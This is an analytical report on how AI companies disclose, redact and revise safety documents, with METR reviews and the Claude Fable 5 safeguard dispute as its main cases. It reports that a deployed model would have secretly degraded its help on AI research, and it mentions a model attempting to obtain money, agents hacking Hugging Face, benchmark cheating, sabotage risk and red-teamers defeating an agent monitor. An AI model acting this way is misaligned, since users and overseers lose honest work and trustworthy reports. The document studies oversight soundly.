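A finding can be good publicity for a company and still be true, so it helps to look at results that make a model seem worse without making it seem more powerful. One example is the low refusal rate for Opus 5.5, which Anthropic put in the executive summary. A cynic could answer that a few admissions make the rest of a card more believable, but that explanation gets weaker as the admissions become more damaging and more prominent.

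It is fairly easy to check which results a card makes prominent. Someone could list every result, mark which ones flatter the model, and see which reach the executive summary and the launch announcement. If alarming signs of power regularly appear there while ordinary failures stay in the body, that would support the critics who say companies scare people for attention. Simula's complaint about safety regressions beneath a reassuring headline is also evidence of selective presentation, but it points to a company playing down its risks.

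Outside tests could settle whether a capability is real. To check Schneier's claim, a third-party evaluator could have Mythos Preview and several smaller models look for flaws in the same software, with the same budget and no hints about where the flaws are. Anthropic's account of a leap in ability would look exaggerated if the smaller models did as well. If they did much worse, the warning would have been accurate, whatever Anthropic's motive for giving it.

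The money Anthropic lost is another clue to whether its warnings were marketing, though an ambiguous one. Anthropic gave up sales by withholding Mythos Preview from the public, but scarcity can also make a product more desirable. The shutdown in June is harder to explain as marketing. The export order against Mythos 5 and Fable 5 barred only foreign nationals, but Simula recounts that Anthropic shut both models down for everyone to comply. If the company's warnings contributed to that order, they were very expensive publicity, but no public evidence shows that they did.

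The most direct evidence would be internal, such as drafts showing who moved a finding into or out of the summary and why, but outsiders rarely see it. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) compared eight release documents from four companies and observed that the evidence most critical to a release decision may stay inside the company.

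## What is left out, and for whose sake?

Companies usually say they leave details out of their safety documents because some could help people do harm and others could help competitors. They might also want to keep information from litigants or regulators, but they rarely say so. A company can't hide a fact from just one reader of a public document. If it cuts a training method so that rivals can't copy it, a researcher who wanted to check a safety claim can't see it either.

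### Details that could help someone do harm

The easiest omissions to accept are those meant to prevent misuse. A full account of how a tester got a model to help with a weapon would also help others do the same.

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage important work, and cut some text from the public version. Anthropic (2025) said the missing text would either "directly increase risks related to misuse" or reveal commercially sensitive information without enough benefit to the public. Readers normally have to take such reasons on trust, but Anthropic showed METR the missing text and asked whether the cuts were appropriate. METR (2025) found them "justified on balance" and accurately marked. Its verdict covered both reasons together, so it doesn't show how many cuts were meant to prevent misuse.

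Anthropic gave the same two reasons in its February 2026 Sabotage Risk Report for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) says the public version lacks five passages that METR saw. METR read an unredacted copy and judged in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that the report generally represented the evidence clearly, though more analysis would have improved it in places.

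### Details that could help competitors

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, gave no details of the model's architecture, size, hardware, training data or training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape" and the safety implications of large models as its reasons. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time. OpenAI also planned to give further technical details to third parties, who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

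OpenAI has since become only slightly more open about how it builds its models. Its GPT-5 card of August 2025 lists three broad sources of training data: the public internet, partner organisations, and material that users, trainers and researchers provide or generate. It does not give the model's size or the computing power used to train it. OpenAI discloses much more about how its products perform, for example in the card for its child-safety classifier, because rivals can't learn how to build a product from its error rates.

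Competitors are also among the readers who could learn the most from a detailed safety document. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that social and legal barriers make it hard for rival companies to share details privately, so they learn about each other's work mainly from publications. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, often talks to researchers at AI companies who read other companies' system cards and risk reports for ideas on alignment training or monitoring. These documents are rarely detailed enough to be as useful as they could be.

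Secrecy aimed at competitors can slow the spread of safety methods as well as capabilities. A company could try to publish only the safety methods, and this might work for monitoring. It is harder for alignment training, because explaining how a company makes its model behave well means explaining part of how it trains the model.

### Litigants and regulators

Anthropic's public account of its training data is brief. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the Claude 4 system card, which describes a "proprietary mix" of public web pages, data from third parties and paid contractors, data from users who have opted in, and data Anthropic generated itself. In a 2025 court case, the company asked a judge to black out parts of a hearing transcript that gave the names, sources and contents of its datasets, arguing that publishing these details would cause it "competitive injury"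 (Anthropic, 2025).

The opposing lawyers already had access to the hearing, so the request would have kept the details only from rivals and the public. A list of datasets could also help other people decide whether to sue, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement shows how expensive such lawsuits can be. But there is no documented case of a company admitting that it left something out of a card to avoid a lawsuit, and a company's lawyers would probably advise against admitting it.

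There is also no documented case of a company leaving something out to keep it from a regulator. The closest example is a dispute with a member of Congress. In August 2026, Representative Greg Casar led a demand for information about Anthropic's security incidents, and a follow-up letter from his office lists questions that the company "failed to fully answer". Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. Casar wanted to know which models and kinds of test the runs covered, whether those were the only incidents, and how a model had tried to obtain money and how close it came to succeeding.

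These are reasonable questions, but the letter doesn't show why Anthropic left them unanswered. The company may not have finished investigating, or may have worried that the answers would help attackers. Casar is a legislator and lacks a regulator's power to demand documents and issue fines.

### Who gets which version of a Risk Report

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has unusually detailed rules on who may read what. The rules cover Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months, but not system cards.

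| Reader | What they receive |
|---|---|
| At least 200 employees | The full report |
| Other staff with regular clearance | A version with minimal redactions |
| The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that helps choose the board | The report, the decisions based on it, and staff feedback |
| External reviewers | The full report, or sections of it, except where the law or Anthropic's legal rights require a redaction |
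| The public | A redacted version |

Section 3.5 of the policy gives four grounds for redacting the public version: legal obligations (including contracts), intellectual property, public safety, and personal privacy. These overlap with the grounds in California's SB 53, and Anthropic does not limit itself to these four. The intellectual property ground includes "confidential business information", which could describe almost anything a company would rather not publish.

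Anthropic promises to keep redactions to a minimum and to disclose each one. It also aims to give a brief reason for each, though it warns that many of these reasons will be "very high-level". The duty to disclose redactions dates from July 2026, but Anthropic believes its previous Risk Report already met it. One entry in that report's table of contents reads only "[Appendix redacted]", which shows that an appendix is missing but not what it was about.

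The rule also has a large gap. It doesn't require Anthropic to mark evidence that was never in the report, only text that was removed, so a company could disclose every redaction and still leave readers unable to check its argument. For example, the February 2026 section on automated research relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic had not published, but it contained no specific redactions for METR to assess. METR did not review whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate.

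In July, Anthropic also reduced the number of employees who must receive the full report. Previously, all staff with regular clearance were entitled to it. Anthropic explained that some information is important to the risk assessment but too sensitive to share throughout a growing company. This is a sensible security measure, but Anthropic relies on employees with the full text to object if the public version misleads readers. Two hundred people can still do so, fewer than before.

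### When outsiders must review a report

Section 3.6 requires an external review only when a report covers a model that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the public version is so heavily redacted that a reader "could not meaningfully assess whether they agree" with the conclusions. The chief executive, the board, the trust or the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, can decide that a report is redacted to that degree. The trust can also request a review at any time, though that review may be private.

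Reviewers need relevant expertise and good reasons to be candid. They cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone there. They receive the report within a week of the board receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They must assess the report's redactions as well as its evidence and reasoning. This includes judging whether the stated reasons for the redactions are convincing, whether the cuts are fairly balanced against the public's interest, and whether any missing material matters to a disagreement between the reviewer and Anthropic. Reviewers can't reveal confidential details such as a model's size or cost, but they can criticise the company.

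These are good terms, and Anthropic has sought reviews even when the policy did not clearly require them. The first condition is the weak point because Anthropic itself judges whether a model has crossed the research threshold, so a mistaken judgement could remove the requirement for outside review. METR's review of the next Risk Report showed how disputed such a judgement can be.

### The August 2026 Risk Report

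Anthropic published the report on 14 August 2026, five weeks after the duty to disclose redactions took effect. It contained a lot of unflattering material. The company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models and revealed an unreleased internal model and a failure in its safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the failure lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with bioweapon filters, until April 2026.

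A company determined to hide embarrassing facts would probably have left this gap out. It was closed by August, so disclosing it gave little help to anyone who might have exploited it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz was sceptical of these documents but welcomed how much Anthropic had chosen to reveal, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

An outside reviewer with the full text can test that presumption. METR published a review of the report's section on misalignment on 20 October and a review of the section on automated research on 5 November. For the second, Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and extensive internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had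 already crossed the company's "early warning threshold".

The private version of the report helps to explain the disagreement. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

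Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its best estimate, but readers learned only which side of the threshold the estimate fell on. They did not learn how close it was to the threshold or how easily it could be wrong, and disclosing either seems unlikely to have helped a competitor.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR released a second, much more ambitious document on 5 November, its own investigation of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and examined the company's internal data on test results, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

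METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this estimate and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It also guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

The public version keeps some of the evidence, which readers can use to challenge METR's estimate. On Anthropic's own index of model capabilities, scores since October 2025 had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'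 models.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR states that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative for these conclusions". Under the terms of the assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them. METR provides a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked METR to remove.

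Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is partly a safety argument. During METR's stay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, and giving rivals research methods could speed it up. A company would also want to keep such information from rivals for commercial reasons, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company did not immediately comment on METR's findings.

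METR writes that much of the missing evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on METR's judgement, and outsiders can't see enough of the evidence to form their own. Readers would lose fairly little by relying on METR if the evidence had all supported the same conclusion.

Six weeks earlier, Cotra had argued against this kind of arrangement. Cotra wrote that outside scientists have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, but as far as possible they should not have to trust its answers to difficult scientific questions. The assessment fell well short of that standard, though METR was open about the problem.

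### Can an evaluator stand in for the public?

In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic defends giving evaluators deep access and having them share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" with everyone else. It says it wants to be publicly accountable, but that some relevant information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. The November assessment contained the conclusions but much less of the evidence.

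For this to work, the evaluator must be independent. Anthropic's terms rule out evaluators that hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no payment for its work and is funded by donations. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in new commitments, according to METR's *Updates*. It does accept free use of AI models from Anthropic and other developers. A bigger concern is that an evaluator needs the company's permission to do another evaluation, so it has some reason to stay on good terms.

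METR's record is reassuring on this point. In May 2026 it reviewed the February Risk Report's argument that the risk from automated research was very low, and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion" (METR, 2026). The argument relied partly on a staff survey with too few participants and badly designed questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The report also left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR still accepted the conclusion, but only because of other evidence, such as its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

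Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. It is in early talks with Hugging Face and others. Accenture and Anthropic announced a partnership in December 2025 to bring Claude to large companies, so Accenture has a commercial interest in Anthropic's success that METR lacks.

An evaluator also needs enough access to find problems that the company did not think to mention. Anthropic's October terms are much better for this than documents the company has selected. Akinai (2026), in a Japanese news report on METR's access, describes six METR staff with company hardware, a place to work, and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team.

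Wider access creates a security risk, because each evaluator is another place secrets could leak from. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in August 2026. Attackers stole a key for using publicly available models, and later probed METR's systems. METR believes they did not reach any sensitive information, but a developer could reasonably point to such incidents when deciding what to share.

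The weakest part of the bargain is the right to publish. Akinai emphasises in the report's headline that Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis, but that freedom can be limited. In November, the company could not block METR's verdict but could remove most of the best evidence for it. METR's right to disclose these removals is valuable because readers at least know how much they are taking on trust. They would be better off if a neutral third party could overrule unnecessary redactions, or if Anthropic agreed to release the missing evidence after a year or two, since the field moves so quickly that old training details should lose much of their value to competitors.

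Cotra argues that publishing evidence lets other scientists see which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to the companies. When the evidence has to stay secret, a second outside evaluator could do part of that job by examining the same material. Anthropic's policy does not require this. Since July, it has explicitly allowed the company to give different sections of a Risk Report to different reviewers, as long as at least one sees each section. Two outside organisations might therefore never read the same secret evidence.

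### What OpenAI and Google offer

OpenAI has also let METR look inside the company, though for narrower projects. For three weeks, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, tried to defeat the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. They found several new weaknesses, and METR published the results in October 2026. A METR employee had done a similar exercise at Anthropic earlier that year.

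METR also investigated an incident in which OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, and its report came closer to what Cotra wants. The report included an appendix on METR's methods, though not its prompts or code, and Cotra thinks a careful reader could interpret the evidence about as well as the report's writers could. A company has less reason to redact an account of what some agents did during one incident than internal data on training and research speed, because the account is less useful to a competitor. The difference between the reports therefore doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI is more open than Anthropic.

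METR says it has worked with Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon to pilot risk assessments. But its list of publications includes five reviews of Anthropic's risk and sabotage reports, and none of an equivalent document from Google or OpenAI. Google may give similar access to other evaluators, so this is only weak evidence that it offers less.

All three companies will soon have outside auditors. Anthropic says that companies signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies, including Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Readers outside the companies will benefit much more if those auditors are allowed to publish their evidence along with their verdicts.

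## What do revisions show about whom companies answer to?

Anthropic rewrote part of its June 2026 system card two days after publishing it, and changed the safeguard described there, because readers had objected. Most revisions only fix a score, a label or a link. Larger ones, in which a company changes a product or drops a promise, are good evidence of who can influence the company, because it has to decide whose objections matter.

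### Forty-eight hours in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. In the launch announcement, it said that if a request triggered the safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training one model on another's answers), the older Opus 4.8 would respond instead. Anthropic would tell the user each time this happened.

The system card disclosed another safeguard. If someone asked for help with frontier model development, such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train large models, Fable 5 would give less effective help without telling them (original passage quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic planned to do this by altering the user's prompt, steering the model's internal activity or making small changes to the model itself. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

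Anthropic justified the safeguard on safety grounds, saying it feared speeding up rivals who might build equally risky systems with weaker protections. But its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, so the safeguard also protected its business.

Somebody posted Anthropic's card on the forum Hacker News that day, and a commenter quoted the passage 52 minutes later. Nathan Lambert, who builds AI models in the non-profit sector, objected the same day in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Lambert accepted that Anthropic had the right to restrict requests openly, but called a model that becomes less intelligent without notice "categorically misaligned AI". He also asked why Anthropic didn't send AI research requests to a weaker model, as it did with the other restricted subjects.

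On 10 June Willison criticised the idea of a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow down research. Jeremy Howard, another AI researcher, argued that a leading company that wants to slow AI development should stop using its own best model for frontier research and let everyone else use it. He said Anthropic's policy did the reverse, which would advance the frontier and increase the company's lead.

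Anthropic backed down on 11 June. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes its statement to Wired: "We made the wrong tradeoff". The company would now send flagged requests to Opus 4.8 visibly, much as Lambert had suggested. Anthropic explained that making a visible safeguard robust takes time because people can probe it to find its limits. It said a hidden safeguard can be narrower, and that choosing one had let it release Fable 5 quickly with very few false alarms.

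### What Anthropic removed from the card and what it kept

On the day of the reversal, Anthropic published a new version of the card with a changelog on its second page. These are the changes that concern the safeguard.

| Part of the card | Change on 11 June |
|---|---|
| Section 1.5, on new safeguards | Anthropic now describes a visible switch to an Opus model |
| Section 2.4.3.1, on the risk to research at other AI developers | Anthropic removed a footnote about the alignment of models with the first safeguard, and the word "further", which had set this safeguard apart from the others |
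| Section 7.6, on model welfare | Anthropic kept its account of the first safeguard and noted that it had replaced it |

The changelog shows that the safeguard changed but doesn't reproduce the old text. The new Section 1.5 leaves out the methods Anthropic had planned to use and its estimate of how much traffic they would affect. It gives no estimate for the visible version either, although Anthropic's explanation suggests that a visible safeguard has to block more harmless requests. Anyone who wants the original wording has to find an old copy or rely on people who quoted it.

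Losing the footnote may also be significant. It was in a section on the danger that Claude might undermine research at other AI companies. A safeguard that secretly made the model worse at such research is directly relevant to that danger, and readers of the current card can't see how Anthropic had dealt with it.

The welfare section has the most detail about the abandoned safeguard. Early prototypes caused repeated failures in the model's reasoning and what Anthropic called "apparent distress", though the launched version did not increase the distress. Before the launch, Anthropic interviewed Claude models about the plan, and Mythos 5 raised concerns. Customers, by contrast, first learned of the restriction from the card.

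The card may briefly have described behaviour that the product didn't fully have yet. Anthropic told developers on 11 June that the change would arrive "starting this week" and that part of it would take a few more days, but the card already used the present tense for the new behaviour.

### Why the complaint worked so quickly

The reversal is stronger evidence of readers' influence than Anthropic's April clarification of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The clarification had almost no downside for the company, whereas a visible safeguard is easier to probe and probably interrupts more legitimate work.

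It helped the critics that they understood the passage, had large audiences, and often used Claude for their work. Anthropic could also meet their main demand with a method it was already using elsewhere. Outsiders can't tell whether the deciding factor was any one critic, the press coverage or private complaints from customers.

The critics did not get everything they wanted. Willison thought Anthropic should drop the restriction entirely, but the company only made it visible to users. Anthropic also did not accept Howard's argument that it should stop using its best model for its own frontier research. Lambert welcomed the quick change but wrote that it did not fully repair the broken trust.

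The US government had a much larger effect a day later, when its export order led Anthropic to take both models offline until 1 July. But the changelog records no change in response to the order. When Anthropic revised the card again on 25 June, with both models still offline, it corrected the summary's alignment rating, a broken link and the description of a test. The card still presented Fable 5 as a model for general use.

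Neither changelog addresses a concern specific to ordinary users, such as the model's worse handling of conversations about self-harm. Anthropic also left the summary's paragraph on alignment unchanged, so it still omits the sabotage result that the research institute Simula thought Anthropic had buried. Simula published its criticism while the models were offline, which may have been too late for the June revision.

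Companies could also draw the wrong lesson from the case. The critics knew about the hidden safeguard only because Anthropic had disclosed it. Another company might decide to make such safeguards visible, or to leave them out of its card. Researchers would struggle to discover a restriction that affects 0.03% of traffic and is designed to go unnoticed.

### What companies usually change

Most of Anthropic's revisions would interest only researchers. The changelog in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 card has one entry, from October 2025, which corrects the first author of a paper in a footnote.

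On 24 November 2025, the date of the first changelog entry for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic admitted that the model had trained on puzzles from the public test set of ARC-AGI-1, a test of reasoning with visual puzzles. It had originally written that the model trained only on the public training puzzles. Anthropic replaced a graph of public test scores with results from a semi-private set that it had not used for training. The correction matters to researchers because a model can do well on familiar puzzles without being able to solve new ones.

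Anthropic sometimes lowers a score long after the launch publicity has ended. In February and March 2026, it corrected results for Claude Opus 4.6 after better detection software found cases where the model had cheated or reached an answer in an unintended way.

| Test | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 53.1% | 53.0% |
| BrowseComp, one agent | 83.97% | 83.73% |
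| BrowseComp, several agents | 86.81% | 86.57% |

BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure information on the web. For the single-agent score, Anthropic marked three suspect answers as wrong. For the multi-agent score, it blocked the leaked answers and reran 11 problems, and the model still solved eight. Anthropic made similar corrections to the card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, where the single-agent score fell from 74.72% to 74.01%. None of these changes would affect a buyer's choice, so the likely audience is researchers who care whether the method was sound.

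One small edit to the Opus 4.6 card changed the wording of a promise. In the previous card, Anthropic had committed to writing sabotage risk reports for all future "frontier" models that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. The new card at first left out "frontier", which made the promise broader. Anthropic restored the word on 10 February to "accurately mirror" the commitment, but still left out "clearly". Few people choosing a model would notice the difference, but it matters to anyone checking whether Anthropic keeps its promises, including a state official enforcing California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

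### The Claude Sonnet 5 chart

The launch of Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 June 2026 led to a more public dispute. Anthropic's announcement included a chart comparing the model's BrowseComp performance with its cost. Anthropic replaced the chart later that day, explaining that the original used a simpler method than the system card's and underestimated the model. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Sonnet 5 closes the gap to Opus model series* (2026) noted on 1 July that the corrected figures put Sonnet 5 roughly level with Opus 4.8.

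Schmalbach, in *Anthropic Changed the Sonnet 5 Chart After It Made Sonnet Look Bad*, was suspicious of a correction that happened to help sell the model. Anthropic has a reasonable defence, because it says the new chart matches the method already described in the system card. But readers could not easily check the result.

On 10 July Anthropic added instructions for reproducing the BrowseComp result through its public API. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' documents, recorded the addition four days later in *Anthropic — Claude Sonnet 5 System Card* (2026). Anthropic didn't link the instructions to the criticism, and it may have planned them anyway. Still, they were more useful to sceptics than another assurance, because sceptics could use them to check the result.

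The tracking service's record also shows why readers should check such logs against the documents. It lists 251 modified sentences, but ConductAtlas attributes most of the changes to spacing, punctuation and page breaks. It states on its comparison page that it captured both versions as PDFs, which "cannot be text-compared". The clearest difference is the changelog at the front of Anthropic's later version, since the original goes straight from the cover to the executive summary.

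ConductAtlas's log contains even less for OpenAI's GPT-5 card. It records that OpenAI swapped the links to related research on the card's web page in July 2026, and made another such change on 30 July. In its 11 August entry, ConductAtlas likewise reported no material change to the safety assessments. The links are suggestions for further reading, so changing them doesn't show OpenAI responding to anyone. The log also doesn't prove that the card itself stayed the same, because a tracker that watches a web page can miss changes to a separate PDF.

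Anthropic is unusual in putting a dated list of corrections at the front of its cards. OpenAI tends to publish new information in a separate addendum, such as the one on sensitive conversations that it issued for GPT-5 in October 2025. Google's cards usually give the date of the last update, but the date doesn't show what, if anything, changed. Every company in the Foundation Model Transparency Index publishes a model changelog, but these changelogs record changes to the product, not to what the company has written about its safety.

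### When the card comes late or not at all

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, describing the release as experimental. It published a short card about three weeks later, after criticism from AI policy specialists. The specialists were still dissatisfied, partly because the card did not mention Google's safety framework. Google published more information over the following months, but people had lacked the card when they most needed it, as they were first trying the model.

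In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians took up the complaint by signing an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. The letter accused Google of breaking the safety commitments it had made at an international summit in Seoul the year before. Google said it was keeping them. The letter put public pressure on the company, but the signatories could not fine it, and the missing documents had already appeared.

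Other companies released models without cards that year. OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July without a card and published one the following month, after safety researchers at rival companies criticised the omission. Each company decided for itself what kind of release needed a card.

California's SB 53 has since removed some of that freedom. A company that makes a new frontier model available to outside users must publish a transparency report, even if it calls the release experimental. A large developer that published the report three weeks late could face a penalty. It is less clear whether the law would have covered GPT-4.1, because that depends on how much computing power OpenAI used to train it, which the company has not disclosed.

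Anthropic has also been late with supporting documents. When it published the Opus 4.6 card in February 2026, it promised a Sabotage Risk Report "shortly after the launch". It published the report on 10 February, at least four days after the card. The delay was much shorter than Google's, and Anthropic added links to the card the same day. But customers were using the model before outsiders could read the company's full argument that it was unlikely to sabotage important work.

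### Do later discoveries reach the card?

A company may change its mind about a model's risks after publishing the card. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of alignment risk from "very low" to "low" in a Risk Report. Readers of the June version of the card therefore see a more reassuring estimate than the one Anthropic now gives.

Companies have good reason not to rewrite old conclusions, because a card records what the company knew when it decided to release a model, and changing the conclusion later could make that decision look better or worse than it was. A dated note can preserve the record while warning readers that the evidence has changed. Anthropic already adds such notes when a benchmark score falls by a tenth of a point, so it could also add them when its view of a serious risk changes.

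### Anthropic's changing promises

The revisions to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy have had larger consequences than most edits to its cards.

| Version | Date | Notable change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Introduced AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Separated dangerous capabilities from the safeguards they would require |
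| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Added a weapons threshold and split the threshold for AI research in two |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Excluded some sophisticated insiders from the threats that level 3 security had to stop |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the industry |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Required Anthropic to disclose redactions in its Risk Reports |

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic promised to define level 4 by the time its models reached level 3. When it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with level 3 protections, on 22 May 2025, it had described some of the capabilities that would call for level 4 but had not fully specified the safeguards. Critics accused it of quietly abandoning the promise. In its defence, Anthropic had rewritten the policy in 2024 and had always expected to revise it, but a promise about future models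 does little to bind a company that can remove it before those models arrive.

The timing of two revisions adds to this concern. Version 2.2 narrowed the level 3 security requirement eight days before Anthropic first released a model under it. In its February 2026 card, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 had "roughly reached" the test scores it had used to rule out level 4 for AI research, and the company now relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey. Later that month, version 3.0 replaced the system of levels with a requirement for developers to make strong arguments that their models are safe.

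Anthropic may simply have found that its old tests no longer worked. The Opus 4.5 card had warned in November that ruling out the higher thresholds was becoming "increasingly difficult". But a company under pressure to release a model would also benefit from loosening a rule just before compliance became burdensome, so the timing fits both explanations.

Anthropic justified version 3.0 by pointing to its competitors. Its earlier policy had committed it to reducing its models' risks to acceptable levels regardless of what other developers did. Anthropic argued that if careful companies stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It therefore recommended strict measures for the whole industry, but wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

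This version of the policy is also written for governments. Anthropic says the best way to implement its recommendations is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough, and it suggests national regulation as one way to do this. The policy is now partly a proposal to lawmakers, whereas the 2023 version consisted mainly of promises about Anthropic's own conduct.

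Version 3.0 lets outsiders see more of Anthropic's reasoning but gives them fewer firm promises to hold the company to. It introduced regular Risk Reports, outside reviews in some cases, and a public Frontier Safety Roadmap, in which Anthropic sets goals and grades its own progress. The company describes these goals as "not hard commitments".

### How one threshold moved

Anthropic also changed its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons between February and June 2026. In version 3.0, the threshold covered a model that could "significantly help threat actors", such as expert teams with moderate resources, to cause far more damage than Covid-19 did. By version 3.3, which Anthropic applied in the June card, a model met the threshold only if it could substitute for scarce experts whose skills are the main barrier to making such weapons.

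This affected how Anthropic could describe Mythos 5. Anthropic judged that the model fell short of the version 3.3 threshold because it could not replace most kinds of world-class expertise. In the same card, Anthropic wrote that the model without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which is close to the kind of help described in February.

Mythos 5 might not have crossed the February threshold. That version required the potential for damage far beyond Covid-19, while the later one refers more broadly to catastrophic harm, so the revision loosened this part of the test while making another part stricter. Anthropic also gave Fable 5 new restrictions on advanced biology, much as its February plan for such models would have required. The revision may therefore have had little practical effect, but someone who read only that the model "falls short" of the threshold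 would not know that the threshold had recently changed.

### OpenAI's framework moved in a similar direction

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and a major revision in April 2025. The first version tracked four kinds of danger, including a model's ability to persuade people. In the revision, OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories and said it would handle such risks through other policies. It also reduced the four risk levels to two, "high" and "critical", so that each would require safeguards.

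Ten months before Anthropic's version 3.0, OpenAI had also made allowance for competitors, writing that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions limit the exception, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

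Both companies therefore changed their policies to account for what less careful rivals might do. In the Fable 5 reversal, by contrast, identifiable readers asked for something and got it within days. A competitor can weaken a safety framework without complaining about it, because the company writing the framework already worries about falling behind.

OpenAI included a list of changes with its revision, but Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out that the list didn't mention a change to the testing of fine-tuned models, which developers have trained further for a particular purpose. The 2023 version had called for tests of these models, and the new one no longer did so in general. Readers can catch an omission like this only by comparing the two versions. Anthropic has promised to keep old versions of its Frontier Safety Roadmap online. If it had promised the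 same for system cards, readers could have seen exactly what it removed on 11 June.

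## Does the same finding read differently in documents for different readers?

Anthropic sometimes describes the same finding quite differently in two documents. This may be because the documents are for different readers, but the company may also have learned something in between or made a mistake. The fairest comparison is between documents from the same few days, because Anthropic knew much the same when it wrote them. In those documents, the intended reader makes little difference to how Anthropic rates the risk from misaligned models, but seems to make more difference to how plainly it describes incidents and failures of its safeguards.

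### How "very low" became "low"

Misalignment risk is the danger that a model will act against the values and intentions its developer tried to give it. Anthropic rates the risk that such behavior leads to catastrophe.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Likely readers | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Risk update for Mythos Preview | Specialists | "very low, but higher than for previous models" |
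| 9 June | Launch announcement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Customers and the public | Level of misaligned behaviour "low" |
| 9 June | System card, summary | General readers | Risk "remains" "low" |
| 9 June | System card, Section 2.4.4 | Specialists | "very low" |
| 25 June | System card, corrected summary | General readers | "very low" |
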